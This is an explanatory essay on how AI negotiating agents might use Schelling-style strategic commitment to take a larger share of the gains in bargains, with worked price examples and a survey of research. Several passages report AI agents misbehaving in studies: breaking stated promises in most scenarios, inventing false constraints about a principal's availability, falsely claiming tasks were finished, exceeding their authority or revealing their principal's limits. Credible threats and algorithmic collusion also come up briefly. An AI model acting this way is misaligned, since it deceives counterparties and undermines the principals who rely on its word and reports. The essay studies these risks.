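# Could AI agents use strategic commitment to extract value in markets and negotiations?

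## What is a strategic commitment, and how can it shift a bargain?

A strategic commitment is a step a negotiator takes to remove or penalise some of their own later options in order to change what the other side does. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic account of the idea in the 1950s, with people, firms and governments in mind. It matters again because companies now use software agents to negotiate prices and contracts, and software may be easier to bind than a person.

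Suppose the seller of a used car will accept no less than $8,000, because a dealer has offered her that much. The buyer will pay up to $10,000, because an equivalent car costs that elsewhere. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. Each limit depends on that side's outside option, which is what it gets by walking away. The $2,000 between the limits is the surplus, the total gain from a deal, and the price determines how much of it each side gets. At $9,000, each side gains $1,000.

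Now suppose the seller sends an agent who visibly cannot go below $9,800. (She is then the agent's principal, and the buyer is the counterparty.) A buyer who cares only about money will pay $9,800, because a gain of $200 is better than nothing. The seller's gain rises from $1,000 to $1,800. The surplus is still $2,000, so the extra $800 comes out of the buyer's share. This is value extraction, which means getting a larger share, at another party's expense, than the two would have agreed on without the commitment.

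The commitment works in this example only because the buyer believes the agent is bound and changes his own choice as a result. If he walks away instead, the negotiation ends in an impasse, meaning there is no deal although one was possible, and the seller loses the $1,000 she would have gained from an even split. The tactic is therefore profitable only if enough buyers accept.

### Why tied hands can be a strength

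Nothing in the situation determines which price between $8,000 and $10,000 the two sides will agree on. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that at any price in such a range, at least one side would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows this. Each side concedes only when it thinks the other will not. In a simple game that shows the problem, each side can either hold out for most of the surplus or give way, and they split the surplus if both give way. Each cell lists the seller's gain first.

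| | Buyer gives way | Buyer holds at $8,200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller gives way** | $1,000 / $1,000 | $200 / $1,800 |
| **Seller holds at $9,800** | $1,800 / $200 | $0 / $0 |

Each party does best to hold if the other gives way, and to give way if the other holds. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and each party prefers the one in which the other gives way. If the seller can visibly remove her option to give way (the upper row), the buyer must choose between $200 and nothing, so he does best to give way. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

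The seller can't delete the row just by announcing that it is gone. If the buyer refuses to pay $9,800, the seller would still rather take $9,000 than keep the car, and a buyer who sees this will refuse. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes this as a general credibility problem, in which a threat or promise that is useful only for influencing someone's choice may not be worth carrying out once that choice is made. He says the dominant game theory of the 1950s had assumed the problem away, and Schelling's work helped push the field to study it.

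Schelling's answer was to make the claim true. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. He can then refuse to pay more without bluffing.

The car seller could do the same. If she forfeits F on any sale below $9,800, a sale at such a price p leaves her with p − 8,000 − F. F must be at least $1,800 for her to prefer no sale at every price below $9,800. A forfeit of $500 would raise her reservation price to $8,500, so a buyer who knew the figures could still hold out for $9,000. In the formal model in Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players can likewise commit because of what they would lose by conceding, and their own demands determine how strongly they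 can commit.

Schelling noticed that the buyer can get around this device by offering the third party that holds the seller's bet a modest sum to release her. The third party collects nothing if the sale falls through, so it has reason to agree. The haggling has then only moved to the third party. The bet binds the seller to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons never to renegotiate.

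A delegate can serve the same purpose without any wager. In Schelling's version, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. The commitment works even if the agent privately thinks $17,000 is a fine price, provided the seller knows about the board's restrictions. Delegation can also work because the delegate has its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

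Delegation has two drawbacks. The seller's contract has to motivate the intermediary as well as gain an advantage over the buyer. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* examines how a contract can do both, whereas earlier work had mostly treated the two aims separately. The seller also has to guess the buyer's limit when setting the floor. If the buyer's maximum had been $9,700, an agent unable to go below $9,800 would have lost the deal and its $1,700 surplus.

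In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling describes commitment as getting the first move. Game theorists call a player who fixes a strategy first, where others can see it and choose their best response, a Stackelberg leader. The seller with the $9,800 agent is the leader, and the buyer is the follower. Schelling added that, unlike the winner of a foot race, the leader doesn't directly control the outcome, because the follower still has to choose, and the commitment works only through what the follower expects.

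Who gets to lead depends on institutions. Schelling imagined a society in which some people belong to a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as binding. If everyone knows who belongs, only members can make an offer that others believe is final. He thought it remarkable that the real world has no such simple, universal way to commit. Much of the interest in AI agents is about whether they could provide one, and who would be able to use it.

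### Skill, bluff, deception and collusion

Several things besides commitment can produce a price of $9,800. One way to tell them apart is that a committed agent lets the sale fail even if the buyer, knowing that the seller would accept $8,000, offers $9,000.

A skilled haggler opens high, reads the other side and concedes slowly, but unlike a committed seller, can still take $9,000 if nothing better is coming. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for language-model negotiators and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, while warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less in them. These are effects of negotiating style. No agent had a way to bind itself and prove that it had done so, so a dominant agent's better price is not evidence that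 commitment works.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets in which AI agents bargain with each other, and found that buyer agents with lower budgets obtained significantly larger discounts on the same products. A budget cap resembles the limit on Schelling's delegate, so it may have worked as a commitment. But buyers with less to spend may also open lower and push harder, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the discount alone.

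A bluffing agent says $9,800 is its final price, then accepts $9,000. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they carry no penalty and bind nobody. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that assurances from AI agents are cheap talk by default, since anyone can start and terminate an agent at will and it may have no stable reputation to lose. Even the principal may disown an agent's offer. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reported that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer as too generous. Some of the literature, including *Empty Commitments* (2026), uses "commitment" for the promise itself. That paper counts a promise as empty when nothing the agent could do would fulfil it. In Schelling's sense, a promise the agent could keep is not yet a commitment, because breaking it must also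 be impossible or carry a heavy penalty.

The line between a bluff and a commitment is not always clear. Schelling described a buyer who is firmly resolved not to budge because he is convinced the seller will give in. If the seller does give in, it is hard to say whether the seller was fooled, since even the buyer may not know what he would have done if the seller had refused.

Deception misrepresents facts, as when a seller invents a rival bidder at $9,700. It fails once the buyer learns the truth, whereas a commitment gets stronger the more he knows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that falsely claims to have finished a job and one that misreports how urgently it needs a shared resource. Deception can also imitate commitment. In *Trilemma* (2026), a set of tests with agents that act for office workers, an agent led others to believe that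 its principal was unavailable at four o'clock, although the engagement could be moved. Checking the calendar settings would have exposed this false claim about a constraint.

Collusion happens among sellers. If every dealer in town stops undercutting the others, the buyer's outside option gets worse and he pays more, even though no dealer has given up the freedom to concede. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews simulations in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, along with evidence from German petrol stations. The harm to buyers can look the same as harm from commitment, but collusion works through a different mechanism and has different remedies.

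### Demands, threats and promises

"This price or no deal" is a demand. However firm it is, the buyer can walk away no worse off than before he met the seller. A threat to do harm removes that option. Suppose the seller's agent will bombard the buyer's business with complaints unless he pays $9,800. Refusing now leaves him worse off than if they had never met, and he might even pay more than $10,000 to be left alone. A threat, in Schelling's sense, is to do something the threatener would not want to do when the time came, so it too needs a commitment behind it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible commitments (ones that others believe they will carry out) could also make credible threats, which would help extortionists. The car example involves only a demand, so the $800 is not a ransom.

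The ability to commit can also leave both sides better off. Suppose the buyer suspects a hidden fault and will pay only $7,500 without a guarantee, so no deal is possible. If the seller can bind herself to refund him if the gearbox fails, his limit returns to $10,000 and there is again a surplus to share. Schelling illustrated this with a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which it would struggle to borrow money. Unlike a hard demand, a promise still works if the other side can cancel it. The buyer may release the seller from the refund, but her $9,800 floor is useless if he can argue her out of it.

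*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats commitment as ethically neutral in itself, but notes that assistants better able to commit are more likely to get their way, potentially at others' expense. The evidence is mixed on whether binding themselves in advance makes people greedier. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites behavioural experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, perhaps because the program kept them from reacting in anger halfway through. It also cites work in which delegation led to more selfishness and even cheating.

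### What AI agents might change

People have always had ways to commit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists moving first, sinking costs and destroying one's own options, as well as devices that need some social infrastructure, such as reputation, contracts and hardware. Most are too cumbersome to use for small gains. It isn't worth setting up an enforceable bet, or sending the board of directors away for three months, to gain $800 on a car.

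Software could make it easier to use a delegate. A seller can put a price floor in the code that executes the sale, where the agent can't change it and no argument can persuade the agent to go below it. But the seller may be able to edit the floor in a minute, so it is unclear whether the buyer has any reason to believe in it. Hadfield and Koh add that a principal generally gains by sending a delegate who is less desperate for agreement, and that a principal can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences, whereas human delegates already have their own. They also warn that if every principal chooses a stubborn agent, the agents may destroy the surplus they were sent to divide.

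Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that an AI negotiator can stay dominant in the face of emotional appeals, start each new negotiation unaffected by the last, and run in thousands of copies at once. This steadiness removes one common way that human resolve fails, but it is not a binding commitment, because an agent that holds its position may still be able to change it.

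Running many copies of an agent can also strengthen a commitment because, as Schelling observed, the advantage goes to the party who can point to many other negotiations that a concession here would spoil. An operator whose identical agents are selling 10,000 cars can say "if I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone", which a private seller with one car cannot, at least if the operator's buyers tell each other what they paid. Speed may help such an agent name its price before the other side has fixed on one. And when each extra negotiation costs almost nothing, an operator can use the tactic in deals too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that in 2022 Walmart began using an automated platform for supplier contracts that its staff could not feasibly have renegotiated one by one.

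Across 10,000 sales like the one above, $800 a car would come to $8 million if every buyer gave in, but each buyer who walked away would cost the seller the $1,000 she could have had by splitting. It is an open question whether binding an agent to a demand raises its principal's average gain once every impasse is counted, and whether any advantage lasts over many deals as counterparties come to recognise the tactic. Answering it requires comparing the same agent when bound and when free to compromise, with the same skill and information and the same mix of human and AI counterparties. Showing that a cleverer agent gets $9,400 where a weaker one gets $9,000 would not answer it, because those agents differ in skill.

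## Who has to respond to a commitment for it to pay?

The seller gains from the $9,800 agent only if the buyer responds to the commitment, meaning that he changes his choice because he believes the agent is bound. If he doesn't, she has given up her freedom to compromise for nothing.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests AI agents against a scripted counterparty that does not take into account whether an agent is committed. The agent bargains for a person over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. After each refusal, the script moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a hidden limit. It accepts any proposal within that limit, and from the fifth turn on it walks away after two proposals in a row far outside it. In 97% of scenarios, the counterparty walked away from a simple "hardball" agent that never conceded. The agent was asking for too much, and the script would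 have accepted a more modest demand. But it would have accepted the same demand from an agent that was free to concede, so being bound could not have helped.

### From noticing to giving way

The buyer first has to know that the agent is bound. Schelling called commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can plainly see and understand it. A buyer who doesn't know about the $9,800 floor will offer $9,000, mistake the refusal for ordinary stubbornness and perhaps leave. Schelling also pointed out that a negotiator whom everyone knows to be cut off from messages has an advantage, because nobody can deter him by announcing a commitment. Announcing one would also have no effect on purchasing software that reads only the price in an offer.

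The buyer also has to believe what he has noticed. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, defines a commitment's credibility relative to the particular agents it has to convince. Published code might convince a buyer's software that can inspect it, but not a buyer who can't read code. If the buyer doesn't believe it, a real commitment does worse than a bluff, because a bluffing seller can still take $9,000 while a bound agent has to let the buyer go.

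Even a buyer who believes the commitment may refuse. Paying $9,800 would leave him only $200 better off than walking away, and Schelling acknowledged that the other side might refuse out of "sheer spite". The buyer may also be unable to afford the price.

The buyer's alternatives matter as much as his temper. If a rival seller offers an equivalent car at $9,000, he will never pay $9,800. A committed seller can then get at most just under $9,000, a gain of about $1,000. She was already getting that much from an even split before the rival appeared, so the gain from commitment is gone.

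The seller may still do better by committing than by negotiating freely, because an even split of the remaining gain would put the price at $8,500. But if the rival can also afford to sell at close to $8,000 and undercuts her, she loses that advantage too. The rival's offer helps the buyer only if he can find it. If looking for the other car costs him $300 in time and travel, he will pay the first seller up to $9,300.

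All this assumes that the buyer can still say yes. If he has already bound himself to pay no more than $9,000, the seller's commitment comes too late. Schelling imagined two parties bargaining by letter, each able to sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, so that both may end up committed to prices that rule out a sale. In DiGiovanni's model, two agents that lock in incompatible demands each fall back on their outside options. Some parties deliberately bind themselves to refuse. Schelling's example is a police officer who, before speaking to the driver, writes the car's number on a ticket he can't erase. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) shows in a formal model that someone who decides whether to approve proposals may gain by committing to reject them when she is uninformed.

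### How many buyers have to give way

Let c be the seller's gain when a buyer accepts the committed demand, b her gain from an ordinary deal, and a the share of ordinary negotiations that end in a deal. The yield rate, y, is the share of buyers who accept the committed demand. A bound seller earns yc per negotiation on average and a free one earns ab, so commitment pays only when

y > ab / c

In the car example, b is $1,000 and c is $1,800. If every ordinary negotiation succeeds (a = 1), more than 56% of buyers (1,000/1,800) have to give way for the commitment to pay. If one ordinary negotiation in ten fails (a = 0.9), the break-even rate is 50%. The rate would be different for other demands.

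| Committed price | Seller's gain (c) | Break-even yield rate, a = 1 | Break-even yield rate, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,200 | $1,200 | 83% | 75% |
| $9,500 | $1,500 | 67% | 60% |
| $9,800 | $1,800 | 56% | 50% |
| $9,990 | $1,990 | 50% | 45% |

A higher demand needs fewer buyers to accept it to break even, but presumably fewer will. If ordinary bargaining splits the surplus evenly, even a seller who takes all of it has to close at least half as many deals as before to break even. Any cost of binding the agent raises the required acceptance rate. For example, paying an outside party $90 per negotiation to vouch for the agent's minimum price would add five percentage points to the rate for a $9,800 demand.

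Real haggling fails often enough to lower the break-even rate. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studied about 265,000 negotiations between dealers and other businesses at American wholesale used-car auctions. About 35% failed, and in 17–24% of all negotiations the sale failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. So when a deal was possible, the two sides reached one roughly 73–79% of the time, which would lower the break-even rate for the $9,800 demand to 41–44%. That range is slightly too favorable to commitment, because the deals that failed tended to offer smaller gains. Measured in money, the auctions lost 12–23% of the possible gains, which puts the break-even rate at 43–49%.

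In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen found that bargaining failed more often on eBay. For the median product, 37% of negotiations ended in impasse even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, which would lower the break-even rate to 35%. But whatever makes ordinary bargaining break down there, such as impatience or misjudging the other side, probably also makes some buyers refuse a fixed demand. A low a may well come with a low y, so the lower break-even rate does not show that eBay sellers should commit to a fixed demand.

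A commitment can produce too few sales even when most buyers respond favorably at each step. Suppose 90% of buyers notice the commitment, 80% of those believe it, and 70% of those would rather have $200 than nothing. Then only about 50% accept (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). The seller averages $907 per buyer, compared with $1,000 from ordinary bargaining that never fails and $900 from ordinary bargaining that fails one time in ten. For acceptance to reach 56% with the other rates unchanged, belief would have to rise from 80% to just over 88%.

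### When the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit

The car seller chose $9,800 knowing that the buyer would go to $10,000. Usually she would have to guess the buyer's limit, which greatly reduces her expected profit. Suppose an item costs the seller nothing and is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer, with every amount equally likely. If she binds herself to a price p, the buyer accepts whenever his value is above p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so her expected profit is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

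If both sides knew the buyer's value and split it evenly, the seller would also expect 0.25, so committing to the best possible price gains her nothing. The buyer's expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The other 0.125 is lost because half the time the buyer values the item at less than 0.5 and no sale takes place.

Now suppose she can learn something about him before she fixes the price.

| What the seller does | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost |
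|---|---|---|---|
| Splits a known value evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Binds herself to 0.5, value unknown | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Learns whether the value is above 0.5, then binds herself to 0.5 or 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| Learns the exact value, then binds herself just below it | almost 0.5 | almost 0 | 0 |

Learning a single fact about the buyer raises the seller's gain by a quarter. Buyers as a group also do slightly better than under the single price, because those who would pay only a low price now get an offer they can accept. If the seller knows exactly what each buyer would pay, her gain doubles and buyers are left with almost nothing. A committed agent is therefore most dangerous when it has access to purchase histories, budgets, or other data that reveal what a particular counterparty would pay.

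The seller could try to learn the buyer's value from his refusals. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known obstacle to this in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*. If a seller deals repeatedly with one patient, strategic buyer whose value stays the same, she can't earn more by varying her price than by repeating the best single price. The buyer refuses because he knows that a refusal today would teach her to charge less tomorrow. Pricing is a special case, though. The same paper proves that in most leader-follower games with many possible kinds of follower, the leader can profit from learning.

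Many counterparties are also less patient than the theory assumes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading language models, and the effective strategies made a sequence of offers to get different prices from different counterparties. An agent bound to one price can't vary its price this way. So when values are unknown, a binding price has to earn more than a flexible agent gets by conceding gradually, which may be more than an even split.

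Sometimes the other side reveals its own limit. When an agent in Liu's benchmark reveals its principal's limit, the scripted counterparty offers exactly that and holds to it, much like the seller in the last row of the table. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70 of the best surplus it could have reached, and the same agent with one added sentence stating its limit got 0.00. The 17 language models that Liu tested revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. Liu wrote the penalty into the script, so the drop to zero shows how much an agent can lose to a counterparty that uses everything it learns, but it isn't evidence that counterparties behave this way.

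Language models have been bad at using knowledge of the other side's limit. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had copies of the same model bargain with each other over groceries. One copy knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only a range for its opponent's. In theory, the informed side should take most of the surplus, but in all five models they tested, the uninformed side got 58–70% of it. Uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of trials, while informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which agents moved their offers towards what they thought the other side wanted without getting anything reliable in return. I doubt these weaknesses will protect anyone for long, because a seller who knows a buyer's limit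 can exploit it with a line of code that sets the price floor just below that limit.

A buyer who expects the seller to base her demand on his limit has a reason to understate it. If he convinces her bound agent that he would pay at most $8,300, the agent asks for $8,250 and he keeps $1,750. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, cite earlier results in which such misreporting eliminates the leader's advantage. They prove that a follower who initially knows nothing about the leader's payoffs can efficiently find the best lie by trying different lies and watching how the leader responds. Online platforms make this easier, because one buyer can open many accounts and the seller will take each for a new customer. An operator who sells to thousands of strangers is therefore more exposed to such lying than a private seller with one car.

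### When the commitment is hard to see

Buyers may also see a commitment imperfectly. In theory, even slight noise in what the follower observes can eliminate the advantage of moving first, as Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games*. Huck and Müller (1998) tested this in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* with a game that makes the reasoning easy to follow. The leader chooses left or right, and then the follower does the same. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

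| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays left** | 4.80 / 2.40 | 1.60 / 0.80 |
| **Leader plays right** | 6.40 / 3.20 | 3.20 / 4.80 |

The follower does best to copy the leader. If she sees his move, he gets 4.80 from playing left and 3.20 from playing right, so he plays left. Now suppose one report in a hundred about his move is wrong. If she is certain he plays left, she will dismiss a report of "right" as an error and play left anyway. He could then switch to right and get 6.40. She can work this out, so she can't remain certain that he plays left. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both play right and the leader gets 3.20, the same as if he had not moved first.

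Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out randomised strategies. With 1% noise, the game above has another equilibrium in which the leader plays left 99% of the time. A report of "right" is then as likely to be true as false. The follower answers it with left about half the time, just rarely enough that the leader gains nothing by switching to right. The leader averages 4.78 marks, almost the full 4.80. With 10% noise he still averages 4.60.

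Huck and Müller's students behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. Twenty pairs played each version for five rounds, changing partners each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose left rose from 13 to 19 out of 20. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session from 3 to 9 out of 11. Most followers treated the report as accurate, and in the noisy games they answered a report of "left" with right in only 16 of 212 cases. Some followers chose right for reasons other than noise. Even with no noise, followers answered left with right about a tenth of the time, which cost them 1.60 marks.

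Later theory has mostly found that the leader can keep its advantage under certain conditions. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that, except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when commitments are observed with a little noise. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) studied two firms that choose how much to produce, where the follower receives a report that is always within a narrow band around the leader's true output. If the follower must respond sensibly to every report it could receive, the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage.

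A cost of observing a commitment may weaken it more than noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, when the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader's move, the payoffs are the same as if she couldn't observe it. A buyer who already expects the seller's agent to be bound has no reason to pay to check, and if nobody checks, the seller has no reason to bind it. But *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) found that when the second mover in a contest can choose how precise a signal to buy, there is an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. Still, a seller who wants buyers to respond to her commitment would do well to make checking it free.

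### Who responds and who loses

In the car example the same person responds to the commitment and pays for it. Other markets separate the two.

| Setting | Who has to respond | Who pays if they do | Who loses if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one bargaining | The buyer | The buyer | Both sides |
| Bargaining through agents | The buyer's agent, and sometimes the buyer too | The buyer | Both principals |
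| Retail pricing | Rival shops | Shoppers, if prices rise | The committed shop |
| Deals that need outside money | The buyer and the insurer, lender or investor | The buyer | Both sides, and often the outside party |

When an agent concedes, its principal bears the loss. Schelling noted that some agents are rewarded more for reaching an agreement than for its terms. Such an agent is the ideal counterparty for a committed seller. In Liu's benchmark, 48% of the agreements that language models reached broke at least one duty to the principal, such as staying within the agent's authority or keeping the principal's limit secret. The principal may never find out. In a field pilot by the AI company Anthropic, which Liu cites, agents traded on employees' behalf, and better models got better prices without the users noticing the difference.

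Limits on an agent's authority can make a commitment less effective. If the buyer has authorised his agent to pay up to $9,500, the agent can't accept $9,800, even if it's convinced the seller won't go lower. The seller then has to persuade the buyer himself to raise the limit, and the buyer may only hear about the commitment second-hand.

When a shop commits to a price, its rivals are the ones who have to respond. A shelf price is already take-it-or-leave-it, so telling shoppers that the shop can't lower it adds little, and they can pay more without noticing or believing the commitment. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and each sells 1 − p + q/2 units when it charges p and the other charges q. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 0.667. If one can visibly commit first, it charges 0.714, the other raises its price to 0.679, and both earn more at the shoppers'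 expense. The follower earns more than the leader, which fits Schelling's remark that small firms may avoid price leadership and leave it to the large one. Coercive pricing goes further, using a committed algorithm to push a rival towards the prices the algorithm's owner wants.

Shoppers don't always lose when a seller commits. Greinecker and colleagues analyse a duopoly in which the leader commits to a quantity instead of a price. The leader produces more and the rival produces less than if they had moved together, and the rival is worse off. In the simplest textbook version, with no costs and a straight-line demand curve, total output rises and the price falls by a quarter.

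An outside investor can take on the risk that a commitment fails. Schelling described an investor who pays a lump sum for a claim on the proceeds of a deal because he expects the other side to give in. In the car example, he might buy the right to collect $1,800 from the seller if she sells the car. She now needs $9,800 to come out even, and can show the buyer the contract. If the investor expects 90% of buyers to give in, he will pay her up to $1,620. He has to decide what the commitment is worth before any buyer responds to it. If he pays $1,620 and only half of them give in, he collects $900 on average and loses $720 per car, while she keeps the $1,620.

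Insurers can decide who gets to commit. Schelling suggested, not quite seriously, that the right of way on the road should go to the first driver who is visibly insured against everything. That driver has no reason to avoid a crash, so the other driver must yield, and no company will now insure the other driver. His more practical example was unions that pool their strike funds, so each has less reason to avoid a strike. Insurance at a fair price makes the seller firmer but doesn't raise her average gain. If an insurer pays her $1,800 whenever a sale fails, and expects 30% of buyers to refuse, it has to charge $540. She then ends up with $1,260 whether or not the buyer refuses, the same as her average without insurance.

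A lender can stop a buyer from giving way. If the buyer needs a loan and his bank will lend no more than $9,000 against the car, he can't pay $9,800 even if he believes the seller's commitment. When 80% of buyers are willing to pay and banks approve 80% of those, the yield rate is 64%, still above the 56% the seller needs for commitment to beat haggling. If an insurer also has to approve the sale, and does so 80% of the time, the rate drops to 51% and she would have done better to haggle.

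## What would make an AI agent's commitment believable?

A buyer who is told that an agent can't sell below $9,800 has only the seller's word for it unless he can check evidence of the limit. The evidence available to him depends on how the seller has bound the agent, and each method can fail.

### Words alone

An agent's simplest commitment is a statement of what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often language models break their word when there is no penalty. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games with three to five players. The prompt listed what the model and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for the model's actual move. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small open model,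 to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the time when they would profit at the group's expense. The first situation can arise in a game where everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers. If two players have promised to volunteer, one of them can back out, gain a dollar and harm nobody. The second can arise in a game where each token paid into a pool becomes 1.5 tokens, which all players share equally. In a group of three, a player who holds back a promised token gains half a token, and each of the others loses half a token.

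The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. The prompt also told them to maximise their own outcome. A model might take promises it had chosen to make more seriously. But a seller's agent is usually given much the same instruction, and keeping to a price floor can lose the sale when the buyer refuses. The buyer therefore has little reason to believe a language model that says its price is final. Reading the agent's reasoning might not help either. Shi and colleagues had another model score the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models the majority of cases showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken.

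### A delegate with limited authority

The seller could instead send an agent with no authority to go below $9,800, as Schelling's board of directors did. The buyer would then want to see the agent's contract. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that, in theory, if both sides send delegates whose contracts everyone knows, any outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other can become the game's only credible equilibrium. Every price between $8,000 and $10,000 meets that condition, including $9,800.

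Secret contracts are much weaker commitments, because the seller might show the buyer one contract and privately tell the agent to take $9,000. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract the other side can't see does not work as a commitment if everyone knows the principal could get the agent to act just as she would herself. He thought this condition would usually fail with human agents, because an employer has to motivate an employee and share risks with them, and the terms that do this may also bind the employee in negotiations. Software needs no pay and bears no risk, so this exception may help an AI agent's owner less. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, described other situations in which hidden delegation still benefits the principal, depending partly on whether the game may repeat and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

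Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that even a public contract has no effect if the people who signed it can renegotiate without friction, because the other side expects them to drop it as soon as it hurts them. Their example, applied here to the car, shows how friction can make the contract effective. Suppose the buyer makes a single offer, either $8,200 or $9,800. For a fee, an outsider has agreed to pay the seller $250 if she doesn't sell. She would refuse $8,200, because selling at that price would gain her only $200, less than the outsider's payment. The buyer therefore does best to offer $9,800.

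If the buyer offers $8,200 anyway, the seller and the outsider would both like to change their deal. The outsider could pay her $100 to sell, which would leave her with $300 instead of $250 and save him $150. But if he can't see the buyer's offer, he will suspect that it was $9,800 and that she would have sold without the $100, so he refuses and the commitment holds. An owner who sees the offers as they come in and can edit her agent's limit in a minute has no such obstacle to changing it.

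### Source code the other side can read

The buyer's software might be able to read the seller's agent directly. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In simplified form, his program is:

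```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved that the same trick works beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Programs can support any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. In the car sale, each side can secure only zero, by walking away, so a sale at $9,990 and a sale at $9,000 are both program equilibria. Readable code can make a demand believable, but the theory doesn't determine which side gets the price it demands.

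The program above is also brittle, because two copies that differ only in spacing will defect against each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) replaced the comparison of texts with simulation. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another inside it until one cooperates outright. If the probability of cooperating outright is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average.

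With three players, the method may never finish, because each simulation starts almost two more on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many rounds deep they simulate. Each program works out what everyone would have done in the earlier rounds, as if the game had been repeated, and can punish whoever defected. These programs can reach essentially every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, but only some of those outcomes without the shared list.

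Another advantage of simulation is that AI agents are easy to run. Some earlier proposals had a program cooperate only if it could prove that the other program would, but as Cooper and colleagues point out, proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible. A buyer with a copy of the seller's agent could offer it $9,000 a thousand times and see whether it ever accepts. If the agent has no fixed minimum price, the buyer will find the lowest price it accepts, so the seller has good reason to hand over a copy only if the agent really is bound.

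Even a thousand refusals in testing don't guarantee that the agent will refuse again, and the copy he tested may not be the agent he ends up facing. The program might also be written to mislead him. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports both deceptive and cooperative strategies in programs written by language models.

### Attested software

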